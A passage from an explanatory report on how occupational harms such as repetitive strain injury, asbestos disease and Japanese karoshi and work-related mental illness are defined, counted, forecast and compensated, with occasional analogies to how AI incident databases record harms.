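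Hadler also objected to the name "repetition strain injury" because it implies that there is an injury, that the task caused it and that the employer is therefore to blame. In 1986 the Royal Australasian College of Physicians strongly discouraged the term because researchers need a description of a condition that does not assume its cause. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to telegraphists' cramp. Lucire went further and argued that the epidemic would end only when doctors completely withdrew the injury theory, because the theory was frightening people into disabling pain.

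Ferguson at first attributed the epidemic to public awareness of a long-standing problem. Patkin, a surgeon and ergonomist, noted that by 1987 Ferguson had changed his opinion and was looking back on a "gigantic and costly" epidemic. Patkin had called for a special inquiry in January 1986, when he was president of the Australian Ergonomics Society. He said in NZPA-AAP's *Australian expert calls for inquiry into R.S.I* that the dispute over whether the condition was physical or psychological was the main obstacle to controlling it, and that it could cost a billion dollars in the coming year.

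RSI also appeared outside Australia, though some critics called it an Australian disease. *Work-related Musculoskeletal Disorders in Korea and Japan* describes an outbreak in Japan around 1960 among the mostly female key-punch operators who entered data for banks and stockbrokers. People there called it key-puncher disease. *Incidence and prevalence of upper-extremity musculoskeletal disorders*, a systematic review, cites reports of rising numbers in Canada, the United States, France and the Netherlands. The critics did have some evidence, since American telephone companies used similar terminals, worked their operators harder and reported few complaints. Australia does seem to have been unusual in how fast claims rose and fell.

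Later researchers have not settled the matter. *Repetitive strain injuries*, a 2004 paper in the Internal Medicine Journal, found that no single cause stood out. In *The Australian RSI epidemic 30 years on*, Merdith (2018) blames a combination of health care, compensation law, industrial relations, the media and politics. He also emphasises the nocebo effect, in which people suffer harm because they expect it.

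### Courts and compensation rules

Judges had no better tests than the doctors did, and had to decide about one person at a time. In Australia, Mrs Abalos sued her employer, Australia Post, for negligence and won at trial in 1987. An appeal court disagreed, but in 1990 the High Court found in her favour. According to Stacks Law Firm's *Was the employee who failed to follow her employers instructions to blame*, the lesson of the case is that an employer cannot just tell staff how to use equipment safely but must also train and supervise them, a result a court could reach without a general theory of RSI.

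In England, Judge Prosser dismissed a claim in October 1993 against the news agency Reuters by Rafiq Mughal, a former employee. He held that the term RSI had no medical meaning because no pathology or clinical symptom could confirm that a patient had it, as The Independent's *RSI is not a medical condition* (1993) reported. Employers still paid compensation after the ruling. Three months later the Inland Revenue, the British tax authority, settled with Kathleen Harris, a typist for 15 years, for a record £79,000. Clement's *Employers face wave of RSI claims* reported that union lawyers were preparing 150 more claims against the same employer.

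Until 1988, the federal law that covered Telecom's staff required only that employment be a contributing factor in a disease. From 1988, employment had to contribute "in a material degree". Safe Work Australia's *Prevention of Occupational Overuse Syndrome in Keyboard Employment* (1996) replaced the term RSI with "occupational overuse syndrome", which dropped the word "injury" but still named overuse as a cause. It defined the syndrome as a range of conditions with discomfort or persistent pain, with or without physical signs.

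In Britain the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council looked at RSI while reviewing its whole list. Its *Completion of the review of the scheduled list of prescribed diseases* (2007) explains that problems of case definition limited what it could recommend for arm disorders, and that the barriers were now much greater for some conditions than they had been for others in the past. The old telegraphists' entry, for a disease that doctors in 1908 thought partly nervous, survives as "cramp of the hand or forearm due to repetitive movements". Diffuse arm pain without a cramp, a swollen tendon or a trapped nerve is not on the list.

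### The American rule and the missing column

Until 2001, the injury and illness log that American employers kept had a column for disorders associated with repeated trauma. The national total rose from about 23,000 cases a year in the early 1980s to 332,000 in 1994, then fell by roughly a quarter by 1999. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Rise and Mysterious Fall of Carpal Tunnel Syndrome* puts RSI at 61% of all workplace injury claims in 1990, but that is almost certainly its share of recorded illnesses, which were far fewer than injuries.

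In November 2000, after a decade of preparation, OSHA issued an ergonomics rule that applied even without an accident or visible injury. An employer had to act once a worker reported a musculoskeletal disorder (one affecting the muscles, nerves, tendons, joints or similar tissue) and the worker's job involved enough repetition, force, awkward posture, pressure or vibration. Symptoms lasting seven consecutive days were enough to qualify. The employer then had to analyse the job, reduce the hazard and protect most or all of the worker's pay for up to 90 days. OSHA expected the rule to cost $4.5 billion a year and save $9.1 billion. Business groups thought the cost would be many times higher and disputed the science.

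In January 2001 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded that physical strain at work contributes to back and arm disorders and that employers can reduce them. Two months later Congress voted to repeal OSHA's ergonomics rule under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets it cancel new regulations by simple majority. President George W. Bush signed the repeal on 20 March. The act also bars OSHA from reissuing the rule in substantially the same form, even with better evidence, unless Congress passes a new law.

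The log column also failed, even though it would not have entitled anyone to compensation or required changes to any job. When OSHA revised the log in January 2001, it replaced the repeated trauma column with one for musculoskeletal disorders. Its definition excluded disorders caused by slips, trips, falls, vehicle crashes and similar accidents, so a disorder counted only if no such accident had caused it, whereas in Britain the absence of an accident had defeated Mr Faulds's claim. Under the new administration OSHA postponed the column, and in 2003 it deleted it. The agency proposed restoring the column in 2010 but withdrew the proposal a year later, saying it wanted to hear from small businesses. In December 2011 Congress barred it from spending money on restoring the column.

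Employers must still log a serious case of tendinitis, but they enter it under "injury" or "all other illnesses", among many unrelated conditions, whereas hearing loss has its own column. Federal statisticians still identify musculoskeletal disorders among cases in which the worker took time off. Workers who stayed on the job with lighter duties or medical treatment are much harder to find in the figures, even though they are the ones an employer could still help when a condition builds up slowly.

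### Does recognition create cases?

Claims or reports usually rose after a condition got a name and a form to fill in, which gives some support to the argument that recognition creates cases. But a rise in claims can mean several things. Suppose an employer has 1,000 keyboard operators, of whom 100 have arm pain and 10 claim for tendinitis each year. The government then recognises RSI. The table gives invented figures for what might happen next.

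| What happens | Operators with arm pain in an anonymous survey | RSI claims | Tendinitis claims | Amount of typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recognition | 100 | 0 | 10 | Normal |
| Existing sufferers come forward | 100 | 50 | 10 | Normal |
| Doctors rename the existing claims | 100 | 10 | 0 | Normal |
| Expecting harm causes more pain | 150 | 50 | 10 | Normal |
| Heavier work causes more pain | 150 | 50 | 10 | Heavier |

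Most of these rows look the same in the RSI claims data. Fifty claims are good news if they come from people who were already in pain and are now getting help, but they are a harm done by recognition itself if they result from frightening people. Telling the two apart requires running the same anonymous survey before and after recognition, and almost nobody surveys for a condition that has no name yet. When an AI incident database adds a category for psychological harm, its first year of reports will be hard to interpret for the same reason.

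Ferguson's 1971 interviews are the closest thing to a survey from before the Australian epidemic, and they support the idea that some of the later claims were for harm that predated it. His finding, cited by Patkin, that half the pain complaints among process workers in 1971 did not fit any clear diagnosis also supports this idea. But he did not study telephonists, who made the most claims, and no one can know how many telephonists were already in pain in 1981.

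Ferguson listed ten terms that doctors used for the same diffuse pain, including fibrositis, muscular rheumatism and tension myalgia. If claims or sick notes under those names fell as RSI claims rose, some of the epidemic was a change of name. People can also start to blame a different cause for the same pain. British researchers surveyed patients from five general practices, and Personnel Today reported that nearly half of the 1,800 who answered in full had had arm pain in the past year. Of those with arm pain, 54% said that their job had caused it or made it worse, while the researchers calculated that arm-straining activity accounted for 14% of arm pain. Much of the gap may be misplaced blame. But figures like the 14% come from comparing numbers of cases, so, like the excess fraction that Greenland and Robins criticised, they can miss people whose work worsened a pain they would have had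 anyway.

Expectation is the hardest explanation to test, because its effects look like those of heavier work. Critics noted that rates of RSI differed between regions, and between public and private employers, among people doing the same job. A nocebo effect could explain this, but so could differences in how willing people were to report symptoms. The neuroticism test does not help either, since an emotionally stable person can also come to feel pain after repeated warnings about a keyboard. A trial that randomly gave offices either an alarming or a neutral leaflet would answer the question, but few ethics committees would allow the alarming one.

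The way Telecom introduced its terminals could have provided a fairly good test of whether the work or the publicity caused the pain. It installed them in 55 centres over about four years, while the newspapers and the union reached all the centres at about the same time. The work would be the more likely cause if pain had appeared in each centre soon after the terminals, and publicity would be if pain had appeared everywhere in 1984, including in centres that still used paper. Researchers would still have needed an anonymous survey to tell whether the publicity was causing pain or only getting people to report it.

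The fall in claims after 1985 is just as ambiguous. Employers had redesigned work, doctors had grown more sceptical, and one group of clinicians cited by Bammer and Martin thought sufferers had stopped reporting because they feared being taken for malingerers.

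## Asbestos disease and harm that appears decades later

An asbestos worker may fall ill thirty or forty years after leaving the job, whereas a keyboard operator with arm pain usually still had the job blamed for the pain. Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist fire and acid and that people can spin and weave like cotton. Breathing the dust can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) and several cancers, including lung cancer and mesothelioma, which usually starts in the lining of the lungs.

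The first British warning about asbestos came in 1898, when the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope and were harmful where they hung in the air. Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late*, found only brief mentions of asbestos in the inspectors' annual reports after that. The 1899 report gave it fewer than six lines in 536 pages.

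In 1906 Dr. Montague Murray told the committee choosing diseases for the compensation list about an asbestos worker who had died in 1900 at age 33. The man's lungs were badly scarred and contained asbestos. The committee did not list the disease. *A Study of Pulmonary Function in Asbestosis* (Regan, 1971) reports that the Home Office surveyed 40 asbestos workers in 1910 and 1911 and found no serious hazard. Another inquiry in 1917 found nothing new, and the Home Office did not publish it.

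Nellie Kershaw worked in the spinning room of Turner Brothers Asbestos in Rochdale. Her doctor diagnosed "asbestos poisoning" in 1922, and she died two years later. At the inquest William Cooke testified that mineral particles from asbestos had caused the scarring that killed her. But she also had tuberculosis, which scars the lungs, so her case did not settle whether asbestos was the cause. In February 1928 Glasgow's medical officer of health told the factory inspectors about an asbestos worker in hospital with scarred lungs. In this case doctors could rule out infection and dust from other trades, and the inspectors began an inquiry the next month.

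### The 1930 study

Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, examined asbestos workers, and C. W. Price, an engineer, studied how to control the dust. Their *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* (1930) estimated that 2,200 people in Britain worked every day in pure or nearly pure asbestos dust. Merewether examined 374 of them. He excluded 11 whose lungs might have been damaged in earlier jobs such as quarrying or coal mining, and found definite scarring in 95 of the remaining 363.

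| Years in the industry | Workers examined | Workers with scarring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

The disease depended on the amount of dust, not on age or sex. In the dustier processes the disease was common after about five years, but among spinners, who breathed less dust, it did not become common until about the fifteenth year.

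The overall rate of 26% overstates how common the disease was in the industry, because Merewether deliberately chose long-serving workers, who were scarce. He corrected for this by applying the rates in the table to 775 workers whose length of service he knew, and got just under one in eight. The rates within each row are probably too low, because all but one of the people he examined were at work that day, so he missed anyone who had become too breathless to continue.

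The study also helps explain why the Home Office had found nothing in 1910. More than 60% of the 775 workers had been in the industry for less than five years, and none of them had definite scarring. The industry was even younger in 1910, so a survey of 40 people could easily have included very few who had worked long enough to become ill.

Historians disagree about whether the inspectors should have acted sooner. Morris Greenberg thinks they neglected the problem. Bartrip replies that this is hindsight, since there was no compelling medical evidence until the late 1920s, and he cites Merewether's reasons for the delay. The industry was small and fairly new, the disease came on slowly and resembled tuberculosis, and the inspectors lost track of sick workers who left. All of this is true, and it explains why evidence didn't reach the inspectors by itself, but not why they failed to trace former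 workers after Murray's testimony. Thomas Legge, who had examined the dust for Deane and later became the senior medical inspector, wrote that "opportunities for discovery and prevention were badly missed".

### From regulation to the compensation list

The Asbestos Industry Regulations of 1931 required factories to extract dust from the processes that produced most of it, and Britain began compensating workers for asbestosis the same year. The regulations were aimed at the manufacture of asbestos goods, which was also where Merewether had looked. He had left out workers exposed to mixed dusts to isolate the effects of asbestos. That made scientific sense, but most of the later deaths were among people who used asbestos products. *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026), from the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, cites an estimate that building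 work caused about 46% of mesotheliomas in men born in the 1940s, with carpentry alone causing 17%.

Evidence about cancer came next. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported on 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in an asbestos textile factory. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with about one expected from national rates. In 1960 J. C. Wagner and two colleagues in South Africa described 33 people with mesothelioma, then an extremely rare tumour. All but one had probably been exposed to blue asbestos (crocidolite), many of them only by living near the mines.

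Britain put mesothelioma on its list in 1966, six years after Wagner's paper. It did not add lung cancer until 1985, thirty years after Doll's paper, and only for people who also had asbestosis or extensive thickening of the lining of the lungs. In 2006 the government dropped that condition for people who had spent long enough in certain jobs, such as asbestos insulation and asbestos textiles.

### One main cause, or many

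The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council has called mesothelioma an "easy" case. Women at one Italian asbestos cement factory died of mesothelioma of the abdominal lining at more than 25 times the regional rate, so the council's usual arithmetic would attribute at least 96% of such cases to the job. Very few people get the disease without asbestos, and smoking does not cause it, so a diagnosis is good evidence of past asbestos exposure. Wagner could make a strong case from 33 patients and no comparison group because doctors rarely saw the tumour elsewhere in the country.

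Lung cancer is common, and most people who get it have smoked. An asbestos worker's lung cancer looks like anyone else's, and this held up the listing even though Doll had found far more than a doubling of risk. The 1985 rule dealt with the problem by requiring scarring, which showed that the person had breathed a lot of dust. But a heavily exposed worker whose lungs had not scarred in the right way got nothing for another twenty-one years, much as the X-ray requirement had excluded miners with bronchitis.

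The difference also affects the statistics. Officials can count mesothelioma deaths, of which there were 2,146 in Britain in 2024, because death certificates name the disease. They can only estimate deaths from lung cancer caused by asbestos, and the estimate is similar, according to UKATA's *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026), a summary by an asbestos training association. Payments are divided much less evenly between the two diseases. *Double trouble on relative risk for occupational diseases* (Watterson and O'Neill, 2015) reports that the British scheme paid about 2,600 people for occupational cancers in 2012, and that all but 90 of those cancers were asbestos-related. Mesothelioma alone accounted for roughly 2,000 cases a year in that decade, so lung cancer can hardly have accounted for many more than 500.

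A compensation scheme that covers only employees leaves people out even when the disease is easy to link to its cause. In Britain in 2024, 375 women died of mesothelioma and officials assessed 195 new claims from women. Among men, there were 1,771 deaths and 1,480 new claims. Research on women who fell ill in the 2000s attributed only about a third of cases to their own work with asbestos or to living with an asbestos worker. The rest probably breathed fibres in homes, schools and offices, and nobody can say which building was responsible. *Compensation for environmental asbestos-related diseases in South Africa* (Ndlovu, teWater Naude and Murray, 2013) explains that South Africa's compensation law excludes people who were exposed only because they lived near a mine. Only two trusts pay them.

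### Cancer of the larynx

The larynx, or voice box, lies directly in the path of inhaled fibres, so asbestos could plausibly cause cancer there. In 2012 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, published its conclusion that there was sufficient evidence in humans that it does. Britain's Industrial Injuries Advisory Council had declined to list the disease in 1989 and 2008. After a request from asbestos victims' groups, the council reviewed the evidence again and declined again in *Cancers of the Larynx or Ovary and Work with Asbestos* (2015).

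IARC considered whether asbestos can cause laryngeal cancer, while the council used its doubling test to judge whether asbestos had probably caused a given worker's cancer. Both relied heavily on an American review of 47 studies, which estimated a combined relative risk of about 1.4. If that figure is right, asbestos causes laryngeal cancer but accounts for only about two in seven cases among exposed workers.

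The relative risk of 1.4 is uncertain, mainly because smoking and drinking are such strong causes of laryngeal cancer. The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council's 2008 paper *Laryngeal Cancer and Asbestos Exposure* cites studies in which smokers had between 9 and 44 times the usual risk and heavy drinkers about six times. Studies that follow a workforce over time rarely record either habit, so if asbestos workers smoked more than the people they were compared with, the estimated risk from asbestos will include some of the effect of tobacco. Researchers who start from patients can ask them about smoking, and in the ten studies of this kind with the best data, the relative risk fell to 1.18. But those studies depend on patients' memories of dust they breathed decades earlier, and random errors about exposure tend to move the result towards 1.

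The average also hides differences between workers. When the American reviewers pooled the most heavily exposed groups, they got a relative risk of 2.02 or 2.57, depending on which result they took from each study. The council objected that the reviewers had accepted each study's own definition of "high" exposure, so the result could not be turned into a rule, based on years or jobs, for listing the disease for heavily exposed workers. Newer studies did not help much. Three reported more than double the risk, but they rested on thirteen deaths among Australian miners, two deaths in a Chinese factory and one case among women at an Italian factory, and none had accounted for smoking or drinking.

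IARC was right that asbestos causes this cancer, and the council was right that the studies did not consistently show a doubled risk in any group a benefits official could identify. Some heavily exposed workers may well have had more than double the usual risk, but the council could not identify them.

Watterson and O'Neill call the council's doubling threshold arbitrary and note that Germany, France, Denmark and Italy compensate people for the disease. They also cite an official estimate that asbestos causes only three British cases a year. If the relative risk is 1.4, listing the disease would mean compensating about ten people a year, including those three. Cost is therefore a poor argument against listing, though the council did not rely on it. Watterson and O'Neill's claim that a heavily exposed worker's cancer may be almost certainly due to asbestos is less convincing, because no study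 of laryngeal cancer supports near certainty.

*Laryngeal Cancer and Asbestos Exposure*, a policy of Ontario's compensation board, the WSIB, treats a claim as persuasive if the worker spent at least ten years in a place with documented asbestos dust and started such work at least fifteen years before diagnosis. Officials can apply this rule easily, but the British papers contain no good evidence that ten years of exposure is enough to double the risk. A few studies suggested that the risk doubles after twenty years.

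The British refusal seems to stand. By October 2025, the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council (2014) had added nothing new on laryngeal cancer to its online list of papers. It may return to the subject, since researchers led by Damien McElvenny reviewed the occupational causes of respiratory cancers for the council that year. The European Commission, by contrast, recommended in December 2025 that member states compensate the disease.

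Delay worked against claimants in another way with ovarian cancer, which the council also declined to list in 2015. The best evidence came partly from women who assembled military gas masks in Nottingham during and after the Second World War. By 2015 so much time had passed that the council thought only asbestos textile workers could still benefit from a listing. It rejected their case because the evidence came from a single study that did not define severe exposure precisely enough. Doctors had also sometimes mistaken mesothelioma of the abdomen for ovarian cancer, which may have inflated the estimated risk.

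### Forecasting deaths from year of birth

An asbestos disease that takes decades to appear can be forecast because the people who will die of it have already breathed the dust. Since 1968 Britain has kept a register of every death certificate that mentions mesothelioma. *Continuing increase in mesothelioma mortality in Britain* (Peto, Matthews and colleagues, 1995) used this register to compare men born in different five-year periods. In every group the death rate rose steeply with age, along a curve of nearly the same shape. The groups differed mainly in the height of the curve, which presumably depended on how much asbestos the men had breathed.

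This makes forecasting fairly simple. Suppose men born around 1930 died of mesothelioma at a rate of 20 per million at age 50 and 80 per million at age 60. If men born around 1945 are dying at 50 per million at age 50, their forecast rate at 60 is 200 per million, since the method assumes the same fourfold rise. Repeating this for each group and age, and multiplying each rate by the number of men expected to be alive, gives the forecast deaths for each future year.

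The researchers predicted that men's deaths would peak around 2020 at between 2,700 and 3,300 a year. According to Hansard (1995), the latest annual figure was 861, for 1991. The researchers also gave a much lower forecast, with a peak of 1,300 deaths around 2010. It assumed that doctors' growing familiarity with the disease had been adding 20% to recorded cases every five years but had now stopped doing so.

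In *The European mesothelioma epidemic*, Peto, Decarli and colleagues (1999) fitted the method to deaths in seven countries up to 1989. It predicted 9,686 deaths for the early 1990s, and 9,672 occurred. This match is only weak evidence for a forecast of the next twenty-five years, because the test covered at most five.

The predictions for Britain were already going wrong. Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues (2005), in *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain*, found that from the 1990s death rates were rising more slowly with age among men born later than they had among older men. This was probably because asbestos use began to fall early in the younger men's careers, which cut their exposure short. Year of birth was a good stand-in for exposure only while each generation was exposed at similar ages.

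Hodgson and colleagues therefore modelled exposure directly, estimating how it rose and fell over the century and how it varied with a man's age. In their preferred version, the risk from a given dose grows with roughly the 2.6th power of the time since a man inhaled it, so a dose from forty years ago adds about six times as much risk as the same dose from twenty years ago. The table compares both forecasts with the deaths the Health and Safety Executive recorded.

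| | Men's deaths a year | Women's deaths a year | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 main forecast | 2,700–3,300 | Not forecast | About 2020 |
| 1995 low forecast | 1,300 | Not forecast | About 2010 |
| 2005 forecast | About 1,860 | 276 | 2011–2015 |
| Recorded average, 2011–2020 | 2,091 | 417 | Roughly level through the decade |

The main 1995 forecast was at least 29% too high. It was still right on the most important point for policy, that deaths would more than double and keep rising for at least fifteen years whatever anyone did. It also correctly identified building workers as the largest group at risk. It predicted that men born in the mid-1940s would suffer most, but the figures now suggest it was men born between 1935 and 1939.

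The 2005 forecast was about 11% too low for men. For women it was far too low, because the researchers had assumed that women's deaths would keep rising and falling in proportion to men's. The heavy exposures in shipbuilding, which mainly affected men, ended first, while asbestos in buildings went on affecting both sexes. In 2024 men's deaths were well below their average for the previous decade, while women's were only slightly below theirs. Statisticians now forecast men's and women's deaths separately.

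### What a yearly count describes

The register recorded 153 mesothelioma deaths in 1968, close to its lowest count, although Hodgson and colleagues estimate that exposure to asbestos had peaked only a year earlier. In the 2010s about 2,500 people a year were dying of the disease, although exposure had fallen to about 4% of its peak by 2000. Because mesothelioma hardly ever appears within twenty years of exposure, death rates up to 2001 gave almost no information about working conditions after 1980. An AI incident database that dated slow harms only by the year they were reported would likewise give almost no information about recent conditions.

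Interpreting such a count requires knowing when people were exposed, and British records of this were poor. In 1930 Merewether and Price wrote that the total number of people exposed to asbestos dust in any amount was unknown, and that finding it out would not be "of any particular value". They meant it had no value for their study, which is fair, but an estimate of how many carpenters and shipyard workers were breathing the dust would have been very useful to forecasters sixty years later.

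Death certificates give an incomplete record of asbestos disease. Statisticians code the dead person's last occupation, which may not be the job that caused the disease, and only for people who die between the ages of 16 and 74. More than 70% of people who die of mesothelioma are now over 75. The standard cause-of-death codes are also unreliable for identifying mesothelioma. Between 1986 and 1991, only 55% of British men who died of it were coded under cancer of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, and 15% were coded under lung cancer. The register avoided this problem because its staff looked for the word "mesothelioma".

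By measuring the asbestos in people's lungs, researchers can now estimate past exposure without waiting for deaths. Levels fell steadily from people born in 1945 to those born in 1965, in line with their mesothelioma rates up to age 50. Asbestos levels kept falling among people born later, most of whom are still too young to have the disease.

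## Death and mental illness from overwork in Japan

Overwork leaves nothing in the body that pathologists can count, unlike asbestos, which leaves fibres in the lungs. A stroke after months of long shifts looks like any other stroke, and the patient often smokes or has high blood pressure as well. Japan nevertheless compensates families for *karoshi*, death from overwork, and for suicides brought on by overwork. Officials cannot see the cause directly, so they use proxies. For heart disease and stroke they mainly use hours of overtime, and for mental illness they rate what happened to the person at work.

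### From hotlines to written criteria

Until 1987 officials accepted a heart attack or stroke as work-related only if the worker had been under extraordinary strain on the same day or just before, a rule similar to Britain's accident test. That year they agreed to consider the preceding week as well, which did little to help families whose relatives had overworked for months. In April 1988 lawyers in Osaka opened a telephone hotline for these families, and lawyers in other cities joined them in June. Many of the callers were widows. One of the first was Chieko Hiraoka, whose husband, a team leader in a bearing factory, had died of heart failure at 48 after about seven weeks without a day off. The labour office accepted her claim in 1989, and the company settled with her in 1994.

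Families whose claims officials refused could go to court, where judges were more willing to look back over a long period. In July 2000 the Supreme Court ruled on the case of a chauffeur who had a brain haemorrhage in 1984. He had averaged more than seven hours of overtime a day for about five months, and he probably already had a weak artery. The court held that he qualified for compensation because long-term fatigue had made this weakness worse than it would have become naturally. The labour ministry rewrote its criteria the following year.

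Families of people who killed themselves faced a further obstacle, because the insurance law pays nothing for a death the worker caused deliberately. Officials made an exception only for people who had completely lost their reason. In fiscal 1998, which began in April, they recognised four cases of mental illness nationwide, fatal or not.

The best-known suicide case concerned Ichiro Oshima, who joined the advertising agency Dentsu in April 1990 and took his own life in August 1991, aged 24. He regularly worked into the early morning and reported far fewer hours than he worked. His superiors knew this and told him to go home and sleep, and to come in early if he had not finished, but they did not reduce his workload. His parents sued Dentsu and won in 1996. An appeal court then cut the damages by 30%, partly because Oshima was a perfectionist and partly because his parents, who lived with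 him, had not intervened.

The Supreme Court rejected that reduction in March 2000. It held that employers must take care that fatigue and mental strain do not build up until they damage a worker's health. It also held that courts may not reduce damages because of a worker's personality if it falls within the range an employer can expect among people doing that kind of work. Dentsu settled for about 168 million yen three months later. The ruling was about negligence and did not bind the officials who decide insurance claims, but their criteria treat personality in much the same way.

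By then the ministry had changed its approach to suicide. Its September 1999 guidance told officials to presume that a person with a work-related mental illness who died by suicide had not been able to choose freely. Claims for mental illness rose from 42 in fiscal 1998 to 155 in fiscal 1999. Until 2010, officials handled these claims, and those for heart disease and stroke, under the open item of the compensation list. That year the government added both kinds of illness to the list by name, and the ILO included mental disorders in its international list for the first time.

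### Hours as a stand-in for fatigue

The heart and stroke criteria of 12 December 2001 count work over 40 hours a week as overtime. Officials look at the six months before the illness. They treat the link to work as strong if overtime was about 100 hours in the last month, or averaged more than about 80 hours a month over any period of two to six months leading up to the illness. They treat the link as weak if overtime was 45 hours a month or less, and as stronger the further it rose above that. A worker can also qualify through an extraordinary event in the last day or unusually heavy work in the last week.

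The doctors advising the ministry had few studies of overtime itself but more on sleep. People who slept less than about six hours a night had more heart disease and strokes, and the evidence was most consistent for five hours or less. The doctors worked out how much overtime would leave somebody that little sleep. A normal working day with its break takes nine hours, and meals, washing, commuting and the like took the average person a little over five. That leaves nearly ten hours for overtime and sleep together.

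| Sleep a night | Overtime a working day | Overtime a month | Link to heart disease and stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 hours | About 2 hours | About 45 hours | Weak up to this point |
| 6 hours | About 4 hours | About 80 hours | Strong if it goes on for two months or more |
| 5 hours | About 5 hours | About 100 hours | Strong after one month |

The thresholds are therefore estimates of lost sleep, converted into overtime hours that an official can check on a time sheet. The conversion assumes an average home life. Someone who spends the evening looking after children or a sick parent will be left with five hours' sleep after much less overtime. This may be one reason why women's claims succeed less often. Of the heart and stroke claims it decided in fiscal 2025, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare recognised 15 of 110 from women and 202 of 701 from men. Another possible reason is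 that women do less overtime.

Direct evidence about long hours was scarcer and harder to interpret. In 1998 Sokejima and Kagamimori compared 195 men who had had a first heart attack with 331 who had not. The odds of a heart attack were about 2.4 times as high for men who worked more than eleven hours a day as for men who worked seven to nine. But the odds were also higher for men who worked seven hours or less, perhaps because some of them were already unwell. In 2021 the World Health Organization and the ILO pooled many more studies and estimated that people who work 55 hours a week or more have a 35% higher risk of stroke than people who work 35 to 40, and a 17% higher risk of dying from heart disease.

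On those figures, long hours account for only about a quarter of the strokes among people who work them, and Britain's Industrial Injuries Advisory Council would not list the disease. People who work 100 hours of overtime a month may well have a higher risk than the average for everyone above 55 hours a week. Japanese officials instead ask whether work clearly made a disease of the blood vessels worse than it would have become in its natural course. This test covers illness that came early because of work, the kind of harm that Greenland and Robins said case counts can miss. But nobody can observe the natural course of the disease in a person who has already had a stroke, so in practice their decision depends heavily on the hours worked.

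The ministry revised the criteria in September 2021 and kept both thresholds. Lawyers for the families had wanted a lower one of about 65 hours a month, roughly what a 55-hour week produces. The main change was for people just below the thresholds. Nishioka (2025), in *Revision of the Recognition Criteria for Cerebrovascular Disease and Ischaemic Heart Disease*, explains that officials must now weigh hours together with other strains, such as irregular shifts, long runs without a day off, short gaps between shifts, and mental or physical demands. The ministry's papers for a June 2026 advisory meeting, *32nd Council for the Promotion of Karoshi Prevention* (2026), show that recognitions with less than 80 hours of overtime rose from about 20 a year before the revision to between 40 and 60 a year afterwards.

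### How an assessor rates events

For mental illness, the 1999 guidance introduced a table of stressful events at work. In December 2011 the ministry replaced the guidance with formal criteria, which gave examples of weak, moderate and strong versions of each event. Decisions had been taking more than eight months on average, so the ministry also stopped sending every case to a panel of psychiatrists. The current version, from September 2023, has 29 events. It added abuse by customers and work with a high risk of infection, and made it easier to recognise claims when work has worsened an existing illness.

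An assessor first needs a psychiatric diagnosis and a date of onset. Only events in roughly the six months before onset count, except that harassment that began earlier and continued into this period counts from its beginning. The assessor then looks for an extreme event, such as a life-threatening injury, a sexual assault or about 160 hours of overtime in a month. If there was one, the assessor rates the psychological strain as strong without assessing it further.

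If there is no extreme event, the assessor matches what happened to the events in the table and rates each one. The rating depends on how colleagues of similar position and experience would generally have taken the event, not on how hard the claimant took it. One strong event is enough for an overall rating of strong. Several unrelated moderate events may also add up to strong, depending on their number and timing, but weak events do not. A moderate event becomes strong if it is followed by about 100 hours of overtime a month.

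The assessor considers causes outside work last. These include events such as divorce, bereavement and heavy financial loss, which have their own table, as well as psychiatric history and alcohol dependence. If the strain at work was strong, they lead to rejection of the claim only when it is medically clear that they caused the illness.

Suppose Ms Mori, who plans production at a printing company, becomes depressed and a psychiatrist dates the onset to 20 October. The table shows how her claim would go through these steps.

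| What the assessor considers | Facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and period | Depression from 20 October | Events since about 20 April count |
| Extreme events | No assault or grave injury, and never more than 104 hours of overtime in a month | None |
| Trouble with a superior | In May her manager reprimands her, without insults, for a late schedule | Weak |
| Doing alone what several people used to do | In July a colleague leaves and she takes over his work | Moderate |
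| Overtime after the July event | 82 hours in the first month, then 104, then 101 | Raises the July event to strong |
| Causes outside work | Her mother dies in August | A psychiatrist must consider whether this clearly caused the depression |

Officials recognise Ms Mori's claim because she had already stopped sleeping properly before her mother died, and the psychiatrist cannot say that the bereavement clearly caused her illness. Her overtime alone would not have qualified, because the threshold is at least 100 hours in each of three consecutive months or 120 in each of two. If she had clocked out at seven and finished her work at home, and the assessor had found only 60 hours of overtime a month, the July event would have kept its moderate rating and officials would have refused her claim. They would also have refused it if the psychiatrist had dated the onset to early July, before her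 colleague left, unless the later strain had clearly made her worse.

Recognition rates for mental disorders differ widely depending on how officials classify the event. According to the ministry's figures for fiscal 2025, officials recognised 36 of the 1,061 cases they classed as trouble with a superior (3%) and 222 of the 403 they classed as bullying by a superior (55%). They choose the category after investigating, and the serious cases presumably end up under bullying, so the gap does not show that officials are sceptical of people who complain about their managers. An AI incident database would produce a similar gap through sorting alone if its editors filed mild cases under "distress" and grave ones under "psychological injury".

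The table also covers some of what the British scheme left out. One of its events is experiencing or witnessing a terrible accident or disaster at work, which is close to what Mr Faulds described. In fiscal 2025 officials recognised 110 of the 164 cases they placed in that category. Under the same criteria, however, officials recognised 17% of the mental illness claims they decided in Tokyo and 41% in neighbouring Chiba, possibly because the claims or the assessors differ.

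### Claims and recognitions

The ministry calculates the recognition rate by dividing recognitions by the claims it decided in the same year, some of which were filed in earlier years.

| Fiscal year | Heart and stroke claims | Recognised | Rate | Mental illness claims | Recognised | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 753 | 172 | 32.8% | 2,346 | 629 | 32.2% |
| 2022 | 803 | 194 | 38.1% | 2,683 | 710 | 35.8% |
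| 2023 | 1,023 | 216 | 32.4% | 3,575 | 883 | 34.2% |
| 2024 | 1,030 | 241 | 30.7% | 3,780 | 1,056 | 30.2% |
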